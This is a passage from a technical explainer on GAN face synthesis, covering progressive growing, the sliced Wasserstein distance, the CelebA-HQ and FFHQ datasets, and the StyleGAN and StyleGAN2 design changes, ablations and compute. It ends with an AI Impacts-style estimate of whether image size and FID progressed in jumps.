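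**Equalised learning rate** makes all layers learn at a similar speed. Common training algorithms such as Adam rescale each update so that its size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. An update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by 10% but a weight of 1 by 0.1%. The usual initialisation methods give layers weights on different scales, so one learning rate can be too high for some layers and too low for others. Karras and colleagues drew all the weights from the same bell curve and scaled each layer's weights by a fixed constant whenever the network used them.

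**Pixelwise normalisation** stops signals in the generator from growing out of control when the two networks compete. After each convolution, the generator takes the $N$ feature values at one position in the image, $a^1$ to $a^N$, and divides each by their typical size:

$$b^j = \frac{a^j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(a^k)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two features of 3 and 4, the divisor is about 3.54 and the results are 0.85 and 1.13. If the features grow to 30 and 40, the results are the same. The researchers were surprised that such a heavy-handed constraint did not seem to harm the generator.

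The evidence for minibatch standard deviation on its own is modest. In a test with 1,000 possible combinations of handwritten digits and a deliberately weakened discriminator, adding it raised the average number of combinations the generator produced from 857 to 881. That gain was smaller than the variation among the eight runs, which was about 40 to 50 combinations.

Later work also suggests that such tricks compensated for weaknesses elsewhere. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed StyleGAN2's special features, including minibatch standard deviation and equalised learning rate, and its FID on 256×256 faces rose from 7.52 to 12.46. A better-behaved loss and more modern layers then lowered it to 7.05 without restoring either trick.

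### Sliced Wasserstein distance

To compare versions of their model, Karras and colleagues proposed a new score meant to show at which scale, from overall layout to fine texture, the generated images differed from the photographs. They split 16,384 images from each set into levels of detail with the Laplacian pyramid, which LAPGAN also used. From each level of each image they cut 128 patches of 7×7 pixels, or about 2.1 million patches per level in each set. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 147 numbers.

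The score for a level is an estimate of the earth mover's distance between the real patches and the generated ones. An exact calculation would be very expensive for so many points in 147 dimensions. But in one dimension, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another can be found by sorting. The sliced Wasserstein distance exploits this by reducing the problem to many one-dimensional ones. *MCBench* (2025), a benchmark for sampling algorithms, sets it out as a procedure:

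1. Choose a random direction in the 147-dimensional space.
2. Project every patch onto that direction, which turns it into a single number.
3. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers separately.
4. Pair them off in order, smallest with smallest, and average the differences.
5. Repeat for many directions and average the results. Karras and colleagues used 512.

If the real patches project to 4, 1 and 6 and the generated ones to 7, 2 and 3, the sorted lists are 1, 4, 6 and 2, 3, 7. The numbers at each position differ by 1, so the distance in that direction is 1, and a lower distance is better.

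A 7×7 patch covers about a fifth of a 16×16 image, so the coarsest level reflects large structures such as the outline of the head. At the finest level, a patch covers only a few pores or strands of hair. The score doesn't measure whether distant parts of a sharp face, such as the two eyes, match in detail. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) adds that the score is of limited use for comparing different GANs, because many don't produce high-resolution images. It works better for comparing versions of one model, as in the experiment below.

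### What each change contributed

Karras and colleagues began with Gulrajani and colleagues' setup, the strongest earlier method, and added their changes one at a time. They trained on CelebA at 128×128 pixels, with a small network and a limit of 10 million images, to make differences between the versions easier to see. The scores are averages over four levels of detail, multiplied by 1,000.

| Setup (each row adds to the last, except where noted) | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
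|---|---|
| Gulrajani and colleagues' setup, 64 images per batch | 9.28 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 |
| Batch cut to 16 images | 46.23 |
| New training settings, no batch or layer normalisation | 8.07 |
| Older method for variety, minibatch discrimination (tried, then removed) | 9.84 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 |
| Equalised learning rate | 4.39 |
| Pixelwise normalisation | 3.56 |
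| Larger network, longer training | 2.96 |

Progressive growing alone cut the distance by more than half. The gain was largest in fine detail, where the distance fell from 12.99 to 4.62. At the coarsest level, it fell only from 8.73 to 6.06. Training also took about half as long.

Even with progressive growing, cutting the batch from 64 to 16 images made the score almost eleven times worse, and the faces looked unnatural. New settings and the removal of batch and layer normalisation recovered most of the lost quality. The equalised learning rate recovered most of the rest, bringing the score to 4.39, about what progressive growing had achieved with 64 images per batch. These changes mattered mainly because they made small batches usable, which the researchers needed for megapixel images.

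Both the network and the length of training changed between the last two rows, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The last row's value is 3.12 in the 2017 version of the paper and 2.96 in the revised version of February 2018. All the intermediate results depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes, and they never removed progressive growing from the finished setup to see how much it still mattered.

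Mescheder and colleagues (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, came close to running that test. They trained a GAN directly at 1024×1024 on the same face photographs, without progressive growing or any of the other stabilising techniques. They used a simpler gradient penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope on real photographs towards 0, where Gulrajani and colleagues had pushed it towards 1 on blended images. Once the generator matches the photographs, a flat discriminator no longer pushes it away from them. Training took about 300,000 updates on four consumer GPUs, with 24 images per batch. They showed random samples of these faces but gave no score for them, so the experiment shows that stable training at this size did not require progressive growing, but not whether progressive growing produced better images. Nvidia's researchers dropped progressive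 growing two years later, in StyleGAN2, because it left visible faults.

### Time and hardware

In the 2017 version of their paper, Karras and colleagues trained the megapixel model on one Nvidia P100 GPU for 20 days. In the revised version, they used eight of the newer V100 GPUs for four days, or 32 GPU-days. BEGAN's 128×128 model had taken about 10 GPU-days, although GPU-days on different chips are not strictly comparable. Karras and colleagues also released an optimised setup with their code that cut training to about two days on eight V100s, with roughly the same image quality.

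Much of the saving came from training first on small images, which shallow networks process quickly. In a timing test on one P100 GPU, with training that progressed to 1024×1024, the growing networks processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues extrapolated from a shorter run that networks kept at full size throughout would have needed about 520 hours, or about 5.4 times as long. The comparison measures images processed, not the quality reached. Once the growing networks reach full size, they process images no faster than the others.

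### A new set of photographs

A GAN can't learn detail that its training photographs lack. Nearly all the public datasets used in GAN research had images between 32×32 and 480×480 pixels, so Karras and colleagues had to make their own, CelebA-HQ. They started from the original web photographs used to make CelebA, which ranged from 43×55 to 6732×8984 pixels and sometimes showed crowds or only part of a face.

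They ran all 202,599 photographs through one neural network that removed JPEG compression marks and another that enlarged each picture by a factor of four. Where a face ran past the edge of the photograph, they extended the picture with a mirror image and blurred the extension to look like an out-of-focus background. They used the positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture around the face, then resized it to 1024×1024. They ranked the results with a formula that penalised blur and printing patterns, and kept the best 30,000, about 15% of the total.

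Part of the visible improvement over earlier faces therefore came from the data. The new photographs were sharper, and cropping them all by the same rule left the generator less variation in position to learn. Some of their fine detail was not in the original photographs, because the network that enlarged them had itself been trained as a GAN and filled in plausible texture. The data also affected the CelebA results at 128×128, where some generated faces were blurry or jagged because the model had learned to copy those flaws from the training photographs.

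The finished model had an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ. No earlier model had been scored on the same photographs, so this number can't show whether the paper broke the trend. The sliced Wasserstein distance was between 3.0 and 3.6 at the middle levels of detail but above 7 at the finest and coarsest, so the generated faces differed most from the photographs in texture and overall structure.

Karras and colleagues described similar faults across their images. They wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism", that fine structure needed work, and that the images often did not make sense, for example when objects that should be straight were curved. They still thought convincing realism might be within reach, especially for the faces of CelebA-HQ.

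## What did StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 change?

StyleGAN, which produced the last face in Goodfellow's row, came fourteen months after progressive growing. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) kept the old discriminator and rebuilt the generator. Most earlier work on GAN design had gone into the discriminator, and nobody understood well how a generator turned a code into a picture. StyleGAN2 followed a year later and removed faults that many viewers had noticed in StyleGAN's images. The group scored both models by FID on the same photographs, so we can compare changes in the pictures with changes in the score.

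### A generator controlled by styles

In older generators the latent code enters at the first layer and nowhere else. StyleGAN makes a face differently:

1. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns the latent code $z$ into another list of 512 numbers, $w$.
2. The image starts as a 4×4 block of 512 feature maps, grids of values that each track one feature across the picture. The generator learns this block during training and uses the same one for every face.
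3. Eighteen layers, two at each resolution, build the block up to 1024×1024 pixels. After each convolution the generator adds random noise to every position and then rescales each feature map with a "style" calculated from $w$.

The mapping network helps separate traits that are tangled together in the latent code $z$. The numbers in $z$ follow a fixed bell curve, and every code has to give a plausible face. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. If one direction in the space of codes controlled masculinity and another controlled hair length, some codes would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would reject them. The generator therefore has to bend these directions until no code gives that combination, which tangles the traits. The list $w$ does not have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

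Karras and colleagues tested this with 40 facial attributes. For each one, they looked for a flat boundary between the codes of faces with the attribute and those without it, then measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary a code was on. The combined score was 10.78 for the old generator's latent codes and 3.79 for StyleGAN's $w$, where lower is better and 1 is perfect.

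The rescaling in step 3 comes from research on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. It goes by the name of adaptive instance normalisation:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature map, $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are its mean and standard deviation, and the style supplies a scale $y_{s,i}$ and a shift $y_{b,i}$. For example, a map with the values 10, 10, 20, 20 has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, so it becomes −1, −1, 1, 1. A style with scale 3 and shift 2 turns that into −1, −1, 5, 5. A map of 100, 100, 200, 200 would give the same result, because the normalisation removes whatever size the previous layers had given the map. Each style therefore affects only one convolution before the next style replaces it.

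This separation lets a user combine two faces by taking the styles for some layers from one code and the rest from another. Styles for the 4×4 and 8×8 layers carry over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. Styles for the 16×16 and 32×32 layers carry over smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the remaining layers mostly set the colours and the finest texture. To make such mixtures work, Karras and colleagues generated 90% of the images during training from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer. Mixing two codes then raised FID from 4.40 to 5.11, compared with a rise from 4.42 to 8.22 without this training.

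Style mixing gave users a kind of control years before 2022, though not control by text.

The noise supplies details whose exact position doesn't matter, such as single hairs, stubble, freckles and pores. An older generator had to produce this randomness from its one input, which used up part of the network's capacity and often left repeating patterns. When Karras and colleagues left the noise out, the faces had a flat, painterly look. Noise in the coarse layers produced large curls of hair, and noise in the fine layers smaller curls and skin pores. Changing the noise did not affect pose or identity, because each position gets its own independent noise. A generator that used noise to set the pose would turn different parts of the head in different directions, and the discriminator would penalise the result.

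### The FFHQ photographs

The StyleGAN paper also introduced a new set of faces, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). It has 70,000 images at 1024×1024 pixels, compared with CelebA-HQ's 30,000. The researchers downloaded photographs with permissive licences from Flickr and used software to align and crop the faces. Automatic filters removed some images, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk removed the remaining statues, paintings and photos of photos. The faces vary far more than CelebA-HQ's celebrities in age, ethnicity and background, and many more wear glasses or hats.

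NVIDIA's official download page, *ffhq dataset*, warns that the set inherits Flickr's biases. It also suggests holding back 10,000 images for testing, but notes that StyleGAN trained on all 70,000. FID on FFHQ therefore compares generated faces with photographs the network trained on, so it would not penalise a generator for copying them.

Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, traced the faces to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts and objected that neither the photographers nor their subjects had given explicit consent. The photographers had chosen licences that allow reuse, but their subjects had not agreed to those licences. By August 2023, 7,734 of the photographs had disappeared from Flickr or become private, but the dataset still contained them. Harvey also reproduces age estimates from a later version of the dataset, in which about half of the faces are between 18 and 36 and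 only about 4% are 60 or older. FFHQ is therefore more varied than CelebA-HQ but not representative of the general population.

### How much the redesign improved the score

Karras and colleagues started from the 2017 progressive-growing setup and changed it step by step. All the scores are FIDs at 1024×1024.

| Generator (each row adds to the last) | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive growing | 7.79 | 8.04 |
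| Smoother resizing, tuned settings, longer training | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| Mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
| Learned starting block instead of the latent code | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| Noise inputs | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| Training on mixed styles | 5.17 | 4.40 |

On FFHQ the whole sequence of changes lowered FID by 3.64, and 2.79 of that, more than three-quarters, came in the second row, before the researchers added styles. The changes in that row could all have been made to the 2017 generator. The researchers blurred the images slightly whenever the networks enlarged or shrank them. For FFHQ they also replaced the Wasserstein loss with Goodfellow's non-saturating loss and the simpler gradient penalty that Mescheder's group had studied. FID kept falling for longer with this loss, so they extended training from 12 million images to 25 million.

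The redesign itself lowered FID from 5.25 to 4.40, a fall of 16%. Styles contributed less to this than the name StyleGAN suggests. In a separate test, Karras and colleagues added the mapping network to the traditional generator without styles and got 4.87, almost the same as the 4.85 they got with both. The noise inputs gave the other clear gain on FFHQ but made no difference on CelebA-HQ.

The 2017 paper reported an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ, but the first row lists 7.79 for the same method. FID scores from two papers can therefore differ by about half a point even when the method is the same.

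Training StyleGAN took about a week on eight V100 GPUs. In February 2019, as the trade site Synced (2019) reported, Nvidia released the code and a trained model, so people could generate faces without training a model themselves.

### The truncation trick

The faces that most people saw looked better than you would expect from FID, because Karras and colleagues generated them from codes near the centre of the range. Rare kinds of face appear in few training photographs, so the generator learns them badly, and their codes lie far from the centre. Staying near the centre avoids the worst pictures but reduces variety.

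Marchesi had done something similar in 2017 by narrowing the range of his random numbers. *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* introduced the name "truncation trick" for redrawing every number in the latent code that exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold improved individual images. FID improved moderately at first and then became much worse, because it also penalises a lack of variety.

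StyleGAN applies the idea to $w$. One averages $w$ over many random codes to get a centre, $\bar{w}$, and pulls each face towards it:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

If one of the 512 numbers averages 1 and a particular face has 3, then $\psi = 0.7$ moves it to 2.4. At $\psi = 0$ every code gives the same average face. Negative values give a kind of opposite face, with viewpoint, age, hair length, glasses and often gender flipped. Truncating only the coarse layers leaves fine detail unchanged. Karras and colleagues did this for the large grid of faces in their paper, using $\psi = 0.7$ for layers up to 32×32.

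The StyleGAN paper computes every FID without truncation but uses truncation for its published image grid. The grid therefore shows less variety and fewer failures than the samples used to compute the score.

### Droplets

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found that most StyleGAN images contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. Even when the blob wasn't obvious in the finished image, it was present in the generator's feature maps, starting at about 64×64 and growing stronger at each higher resolution. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to detect such a regular flaw. In perhaps one image in a thousand, the blob didn't form and the image was badly corrupted, so the generator evidently depended on the blob.

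The StyleGAN2 paper traced the blobs in StyleGAN's images to adaptive instance normalisation. This operation resets every feature map to the same spread, which destroys information about how strong one map is relative to another. A generator can get around this by producing a spike, a single very large value in the map. Suppose a map has 100 positions, about half at +1 and half at −1. Its standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves a difference of 2 between the two values. If one position jumps to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 10 and the difference shrinks to 0.2. The height of the spike therefore sets the strength of everything else in the map, and the spike appears in the picture as a droplet.

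This explanation began as a hypothesis, but the group found good evidence for it when they removed the normalisation and the droplets vanished completely. Removing it without a replacement would have ruined style mixing, however, because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and that amplification has to be undone before the next layer.

Their replacement, weight demodulation, corrects the weights of the convolution and leaves the feature maps alone. Let $w_{ijk}$ be the weight that connects input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the filter (this $w$ is a network weight, not the list from the mapping network), and let $s_i$ be the style's scale for input map $i$. Then

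$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. The first formula applies the style. If the input maps are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the output's standard deviation is the square root of the summed squares, so dividing by it brings the output back to 1. With two input maps, a weight of 1 for each and scales of 5 and 12, the styled weights are 5 and 12, the divisor is 13 and the final weights are 0.38 and 0.92. Doubling both scales changes nothing.

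The divisor depends on the weights and the style, not on the values in the feature map, so a spike in the map no longer changes the strength of the rest. This correction is less exact than the old one because it holds only on average, under assumptions that real feature maps only partly satisfy, but it removed the droplets and preserved style mixing.

FID barely moved, from 4.40 to 4.39, although the change removed a flaw present in most images. Precision and recall changed more. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble the training photographs, fell from 0.721 to 0.702. Recall, the share of the training photographs that the generator can produce, rose from 0.399 to 0.425.

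Karras and colleagues suspected that the features used to compute these scores were at fault. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, including the one that FID uses, rely heavily on texture, while people judge objects mainly by shape. In one example, two generators of cat pictures had the same FID, 8.53, and similar precision and recall, but one produced correctly shaped cats noticeably more often.

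### Uneven quality

Perceptual path length, introduced in the StyleGAN paper, did separate the two cat generators. To compute it, one changes a code by a tiny step, measures how different the two images look using a distance fitted to human judgments of similarity, divides by the square of the step size, and averages over many codes. A low value means the picture changes smoothly as the code changes. When the group sorted StyleGAN's cats by this measure, most of the smoothest tenth were good images and most of the least smooth tenth were broken.

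The researchers could only conjecture about the reason. The discriminator penalises broken images, and the generator's quickest remedy would be to stretch the region of codes that gives good images, which would squeeze the bad ones into small regions where the picture changes rapidly. This would improve the average image at first, but the distortions would accumulate and make later training worse.

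Training the generator for the shortest possible path would not work, because the shortest path of all belongs to a generator that always makes the same image. Path length regularisation instead asks that a step of fixed size in $w$ change the image by a fixed amount, whatever the starting point and direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\;y\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left(\lVert J_w^T\, y\rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

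$J_w$ is the matrix that records how much each pixel value changes when each of the 512 numbers in $w$ changes. The image $y$ is random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\lVert J_w^T y\rVert_2$. If $a$ is 2 and a code gives a length of 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. At 1024×1024 the full matrix would have about 1.6 billion entries per face, but the penalty can be computed without building it. The product $J_w^T y$ equals the gradient of the single number $g(w)\cdot y$ with respect to $w$, where $g(w)$ is the generated image, so one ordinary backward pass through the network computes the product.

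The penalty works because a list of 512 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6. If the generator stretches all directions in the space of $w$ by the same factor, the length in the formula is nearly the same every time and the penalty is close to its minimum. Uneven stretching makes the length vary, which raises the penalty. The trained networks stretched the directions more evenly than before, though not perfectly.

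On FFHQ, the penalty lowered the path length from 158.0 to 122.5, but FID only from 4.38 to 4.34. On photographs of cars, which vary more, FID got worse. Calculating the penalty takes a lot of computation, so Karras and colleagues did it only once every eight generator updates. They also reduced the discriminator's gradient penalty to once every 16 updates, and neither the pictures nor the scores got worse.

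StyleGAN2's smoother generator also made its images easier to identify. One can search for the code that makes the generator reproduce a given image. This search succeeded almost perfectly for StyleGAN2's own images but left clear differences for real photographs. Anyone with the network could therefore tell almost unambiguously whether it had made a picture, which had not worked reliably with the original StyleGAN.

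### Teeth that did not follow the head

Progressive growing left a fault that is easiest to see in animation. As a generated head turned, the teeth stayed aligned with the camera, and features such as eyes stuck in one place and then jumped to another. Karras and colleagues believed, but did not prove, that the training schedule was the cause. In their account, each resolution serves for a while as the final output, so its layers learn to produce the sharpest detail they can. The excess detail remains in the intermediate layers and ties features to particular positions. Their feature maps from networks trained with and without progressive growing fit this account.

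They wanted to keep progressive growing's coarse-to-fine order of training without adding layers along the way. They tried three designs for each network, all at full size from the start:

- the original chain of layers;
- skip connections, in which each resolution of the generator produces its own colour image and the network enlarges them all and adds them up, while the discriminator receives shrunken copies of the picture at each resolution;
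- residual connections, in which each block adds its result to its input, so that it only has to learn a change.

The best of the nine generator-discriminator combinations tested on FFHQ paired a skip generator with a residual discriminator and had an FID of 3.31. The residual discriminator lowered FID with all three generators, and the skip generator reduced perceptual path length with all three discriminators. The skip generator resembles LAPGAN's pyramid from 2015, except that a single discriminator evaluates the whole image.

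The original chain of layers had an FID of 4.32 without progressive growing and 4.34 with it. By late 2019, FID on faces no longer depended on progressive growing, which had made megapixel faces possible two years earlier. However, removing it from the old design about doubled the path length, from 122.5 to 265.

In StyleGAN2's images, teeth now moved with the head, but finer detail still did not. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) showed in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that hair and fur in these images largely stayed at fixed pixel positions while the subject moved. One cause was the way generators enlarge images. If a network doubles a 4×4 grid by copying each value into a 2×2 square, later layers can distinguish odd positions from even ones, and over several doublings they can determine exact positions in the picture.

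The noise inputs also let the network infer pixel positions. Removing them improved FID from 4.79 to 4.54 on an unaligned version of FFHQ at 256×256, although adding them had been one of StyleGAN's clearest gains in 2018. The finished StyleGAN3 fixed the sticking but only matched StyleGAN2's FID, so this was another improvement that viewers would notice in a video but FID did not measure.

### A sharpened 512-pixel image

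The skip generator adds up a separate picture from each resolution, so Karras and colleagues could measure how much each one contributed. Throughout training, they compared how strongly the pixel values from each resolution varied across 1,024 random faces. The low resolutions dominated early on, and the emphasis then shifted towards the higher ones, much as in progressive growing. They expected the 1024×1024 layers to dominate by the end, but those layers never did. When they inspected the images, they found that the faces lacked some of the pixel-level detail of the photographs and described them as "sharpened versions of 512²" images.

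The pictures therefore had less detail than their nominal resolution implied. The most likely cause was that the last layers were too small, so the group doubled the number of feature maps in every layer from 64×64 upwards. This increased the generator from 25 million to 30 million weights and the discriminator from 24 million to 29 million. The top resolution then contributed much more to the image, and FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84.

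### The full sequence on FFHQ

| Version (each row adds to the last, except where noted) | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| Less frequent penalties | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length regularisation | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| No progressive growing, new connections | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
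| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
| Original StyleGAN with larger networks (separate test) | 3.98 | 199.2 | 0.716 | 0.422 |

FID fell by 1.56 in total. The changes that removed the droplets and smoothed the generator account for 0.06 of that, and the new connections and larger networks account for the rest. Differences of 0.01 mean very little here, because each score averages ten measurements of a single training run, taken at the point where its FID was lowest.

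The last row shows that larger networks alone would have taken the original StyleGAN only to 3.98, so most of the gain depended on the new design.

StyleGAN2 had lower precision than StyleGAN but higher recall. Karras and colleagues welcomed this change because truncation can convert recall into precision when a user wants better individual images, but nothing can convert precision into recall. A good deal of the improvement in FID therefore came from greater variety, so the drop from 4.40 to 2.84 does not mean that each portrait became a third more realistic.

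Later work limits the group's 2018 conclusion that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior" to a style-based one. Huang and colleagues removed features including the mapping network, the styles and the noise from StyleGAN2, and their finished model still reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ at 256×256, against StyleGAN2's 3.78, with networks of about the same size. They also observed that StyleGAN's basic structure still resembled DCGAN's from 2015. Styles were not the only way to reach this level of fidelity, though they also gave users scale-by-scale control that a traditional generator lacks.

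### What it cost

StyleGAN2's final FFHQ model took nine days to train on eight V100 GPUs, or 72 GPU-days. StyleGAN had needed about 56 GPU-days on the same kind of chip, and the revised progressive-growing model 32. Each paper used more computing power than the last, as Barnett remarked, but the amount only a little more than doubled in two years. More efficient code helped limit the increase. Before its networks were enlarged, StyleGAN2 processed 61 images a second, compared with 37 for the original StyleGAN, and the larger version still processed 31.

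The whole StyleGAN2 project used about 51 GPU-years of computing and 132 MWh of electricity. The final training run used 0.68 MWh, or 0.5% of the electricity. About half of the energy went into early exploration, a quarter into testing the ideas that remained, and a quarter into producing the paper and the public release. Another laboratory could train a generator on its own photographs using roughly as much electricity as the final run.

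## How smooth was the improvement when it is measured?

Barnett said that no GAN project had leapt ahead by a huge margin, but he gave no numbers. Papers from the period include three kinds of measurement that can test his claim: the size of the generated faces, FID on face photographs, and scores on other collections, such as LSUN bedrooms. FID seems to have improved smoothly, but image size jumped in 2017.

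### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, has tried to find out how often technology advances in jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out a way to measure a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same advance:

1. List the best result known at each date.
2. Calculate the earlier rate of progress from the points before the one under test, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth.
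3. Work out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

In the group's example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed years means that a record that stalls for a long time and then catches up to its earlier trend doesn't count as a jump.

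The method needs at least two earlier points. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-formed trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applied the method to 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge spans and chess programs. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 20 of 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical proportion.

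### Image size

Only the record of image size goes back to the first GAN.

| Date | Model | Width of the faces in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Original GAN | 48 |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | 64 |
| June 2016 | CoGAN | 128 |
| March 2017 | BEGAN | 128 (up to 256, with less sharpness) |
| June 2017 | Marchesi's enlarged DCGAN | 1024 |
| October 2017 | Progressive growing | 1024 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | 1024 |
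| December 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 1024 |

The simplest calculation compares the image widths of the original GAN, BEGAN and progressive growing. Between the original GAN in June 2014 and BEGAN in March 2017, the width grew from 48 to 128 pixels, which is $\log_2(128/48) \approx 1.42$ doublings in 2.75 years, or 0.515 a year. Progressive growing then raised it from 128 to 1024 pixels, three doublings that would have taken $3/0.515 \approx 5.8$ years at the earlier rate. That one paper therefore looks like about six years of progress.

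That figure is too high because it doesn't subtract the seven months since BEGAN. Subtracting them reduces the jump to 5.2 years. The date for 128 pixels is also wrong, because Liu and Tuzel had trained CoGAN on faces of that size nine months before BEGAN. With the earlier date, the width had been growing by 0.71 doublings a year, so the step equals 4.2 years of growth at that rate. Subtracting the sixteen months since CoGAN leaves a jump of 2.9 years.

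Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Last record before progressive growing | Assumed trend | Step in years of earlier progress | Jump after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGAN at 128 pixels | Exponential | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| CoGAN at 128 pixels | Exponential | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| BEGAN at 256 pixels | Exponential | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| CoGAN at 128 pixels | Linear in width | 22 | 21 |
| CoGAN at 128 pixels | Linear in total pixels | 147 | 145 |

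The last two rows would make progressive growing a moderate or even a large discontinuity. But AI Impacts uses a linear trend for curves that don't bend upwards, and this one does. The width grew by 16 pixels in the 17 months before DCGAN and by 64 in the seven months after it. An exponential trend also gives the same result for width and total pixels, because switching to total pixels doubles both the earlier growth and the new step on a log scale. A jump of two to five years is therefore the fairer estimate, and about three is the best single figure.

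If Marchesi's work is counted, the jump moves to his paper. His megapixel faces came a year after CoGAN, so they were 3.2 years ahead of the trend, and progressive growing did not raise the record when it followed four months later. But if his faces count as only 512 pixels wide, because most of his training photographs were smaller than that, the jump splits into two: 1.8 years for Marchesi and about half a year for Nvidia's progressive growing.

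The record for faces also lagged behind what GANs could do with other subjects. Berthelot and colleagues mentioned birds and flowers at up to 256×256 pixels, and the 512-pixel record that Marchesi cited came from CycleGAN. CycleGAN starts with a real photograph and turns it into another picture, which is easier than making a face from random numbers, but its results show that networks that produce images of that size could be trained before June 2017.

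A three-year jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is almost impossible to reach in such a young field. At the earlier rate, a ten-year jump in October 2017 would have required faces about 33,000 pixels wide. AI Impacts had the same problem with AlexNet, the 2012 network widely credited with starting the boom in neural image recognition. AlexNet was not a ten-year jump either when measured against only two earlier years of competition results.

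The jump is better compared with the age of the field. GANs were a little over three years old when one step put their images about three years ahead of the 2014–2016 trend in width, which would have reached 1024 pixels in about September 2020. That step accounted for three of the 4.4 doublings in width between 2014 and 2019, and the width then stayed at 1024 pixels.

### FID on faces

Measured by FID, the improvement looks smoother. Three scores can be compared for FFHQ at full size. The first is for the progressive-growing method of 2017, which Nvidia's researchers retrained on the new photographs for the StyleGAN paper.

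| Date of the method | Model | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Progressive growing | 8.04 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | 4.40 |
| December 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 2.84 |

FID fell by about 40% a year over the first interval and 35% a year over the second. If the first rate had continued, StyleGAN2 would have scored about 2.62. Its actual score was roughly two months behind that trend, which is what we would expect from continuous progress.

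However, this test covers only one model. AI Impacts' method can't test StyleGAN, which has only one earlier data point, or progressive growing, which has none. The series starts with the progressive growing paper, which made the jump in image size, so a steady decline after 2017 doesn't show whether that paper was a leap in quality.

The slope also depends on the dataset and the starting point. Moving from progressive growing to StyleGAN lowered FID by 34% on CelebA-HQ, compared with 45% on FFHQ. Better training settings alone brought the 2017 design down to 5.25 on FFHQ. Starting from 5.25 would make the trend before StyleGAN2 much flatter and put StyleGAN2 about 1.9 years ahead of it. AI Impacts' rule is to record the best result known at each date, not the best possible, which supports starting from 8.04. But the series is weak evidence of smooth progress, because it has only three points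 and changing one of them alters the trend so much.

The scoring was at least fairly consistent. Karras and colleagues compared generated faces with 50,000 images drawn at random from the training set and reported the lowest FID each model reached during training. A year later they again reported the lowest FID and obtained the same 4.40 for StyleGAN. Choosing the lowest FID makes a model look a little better than it would at an average point in training, but it does so for all the models.

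Nvidia produced all three scores, on a dataset it had made itself. The scores can show whether Nvidia's own progress was steady, but not whether Nvidia was pulling away from everyone else, which was the part of Barnett's definition he cared about most.

### Bedrooms and small photographs

GAN research on LSUN bedrooms goes back further, to 2015, but the early FID scores aren't directly comparable. Heusel and colleagues' FID of 57.5 came from a DCGAN, which makes 64×64 images, while Karras and colleagues generated bedrooms at 256×256 in 2017. A fall in FID between the two would reflect both better images and the change in image size.

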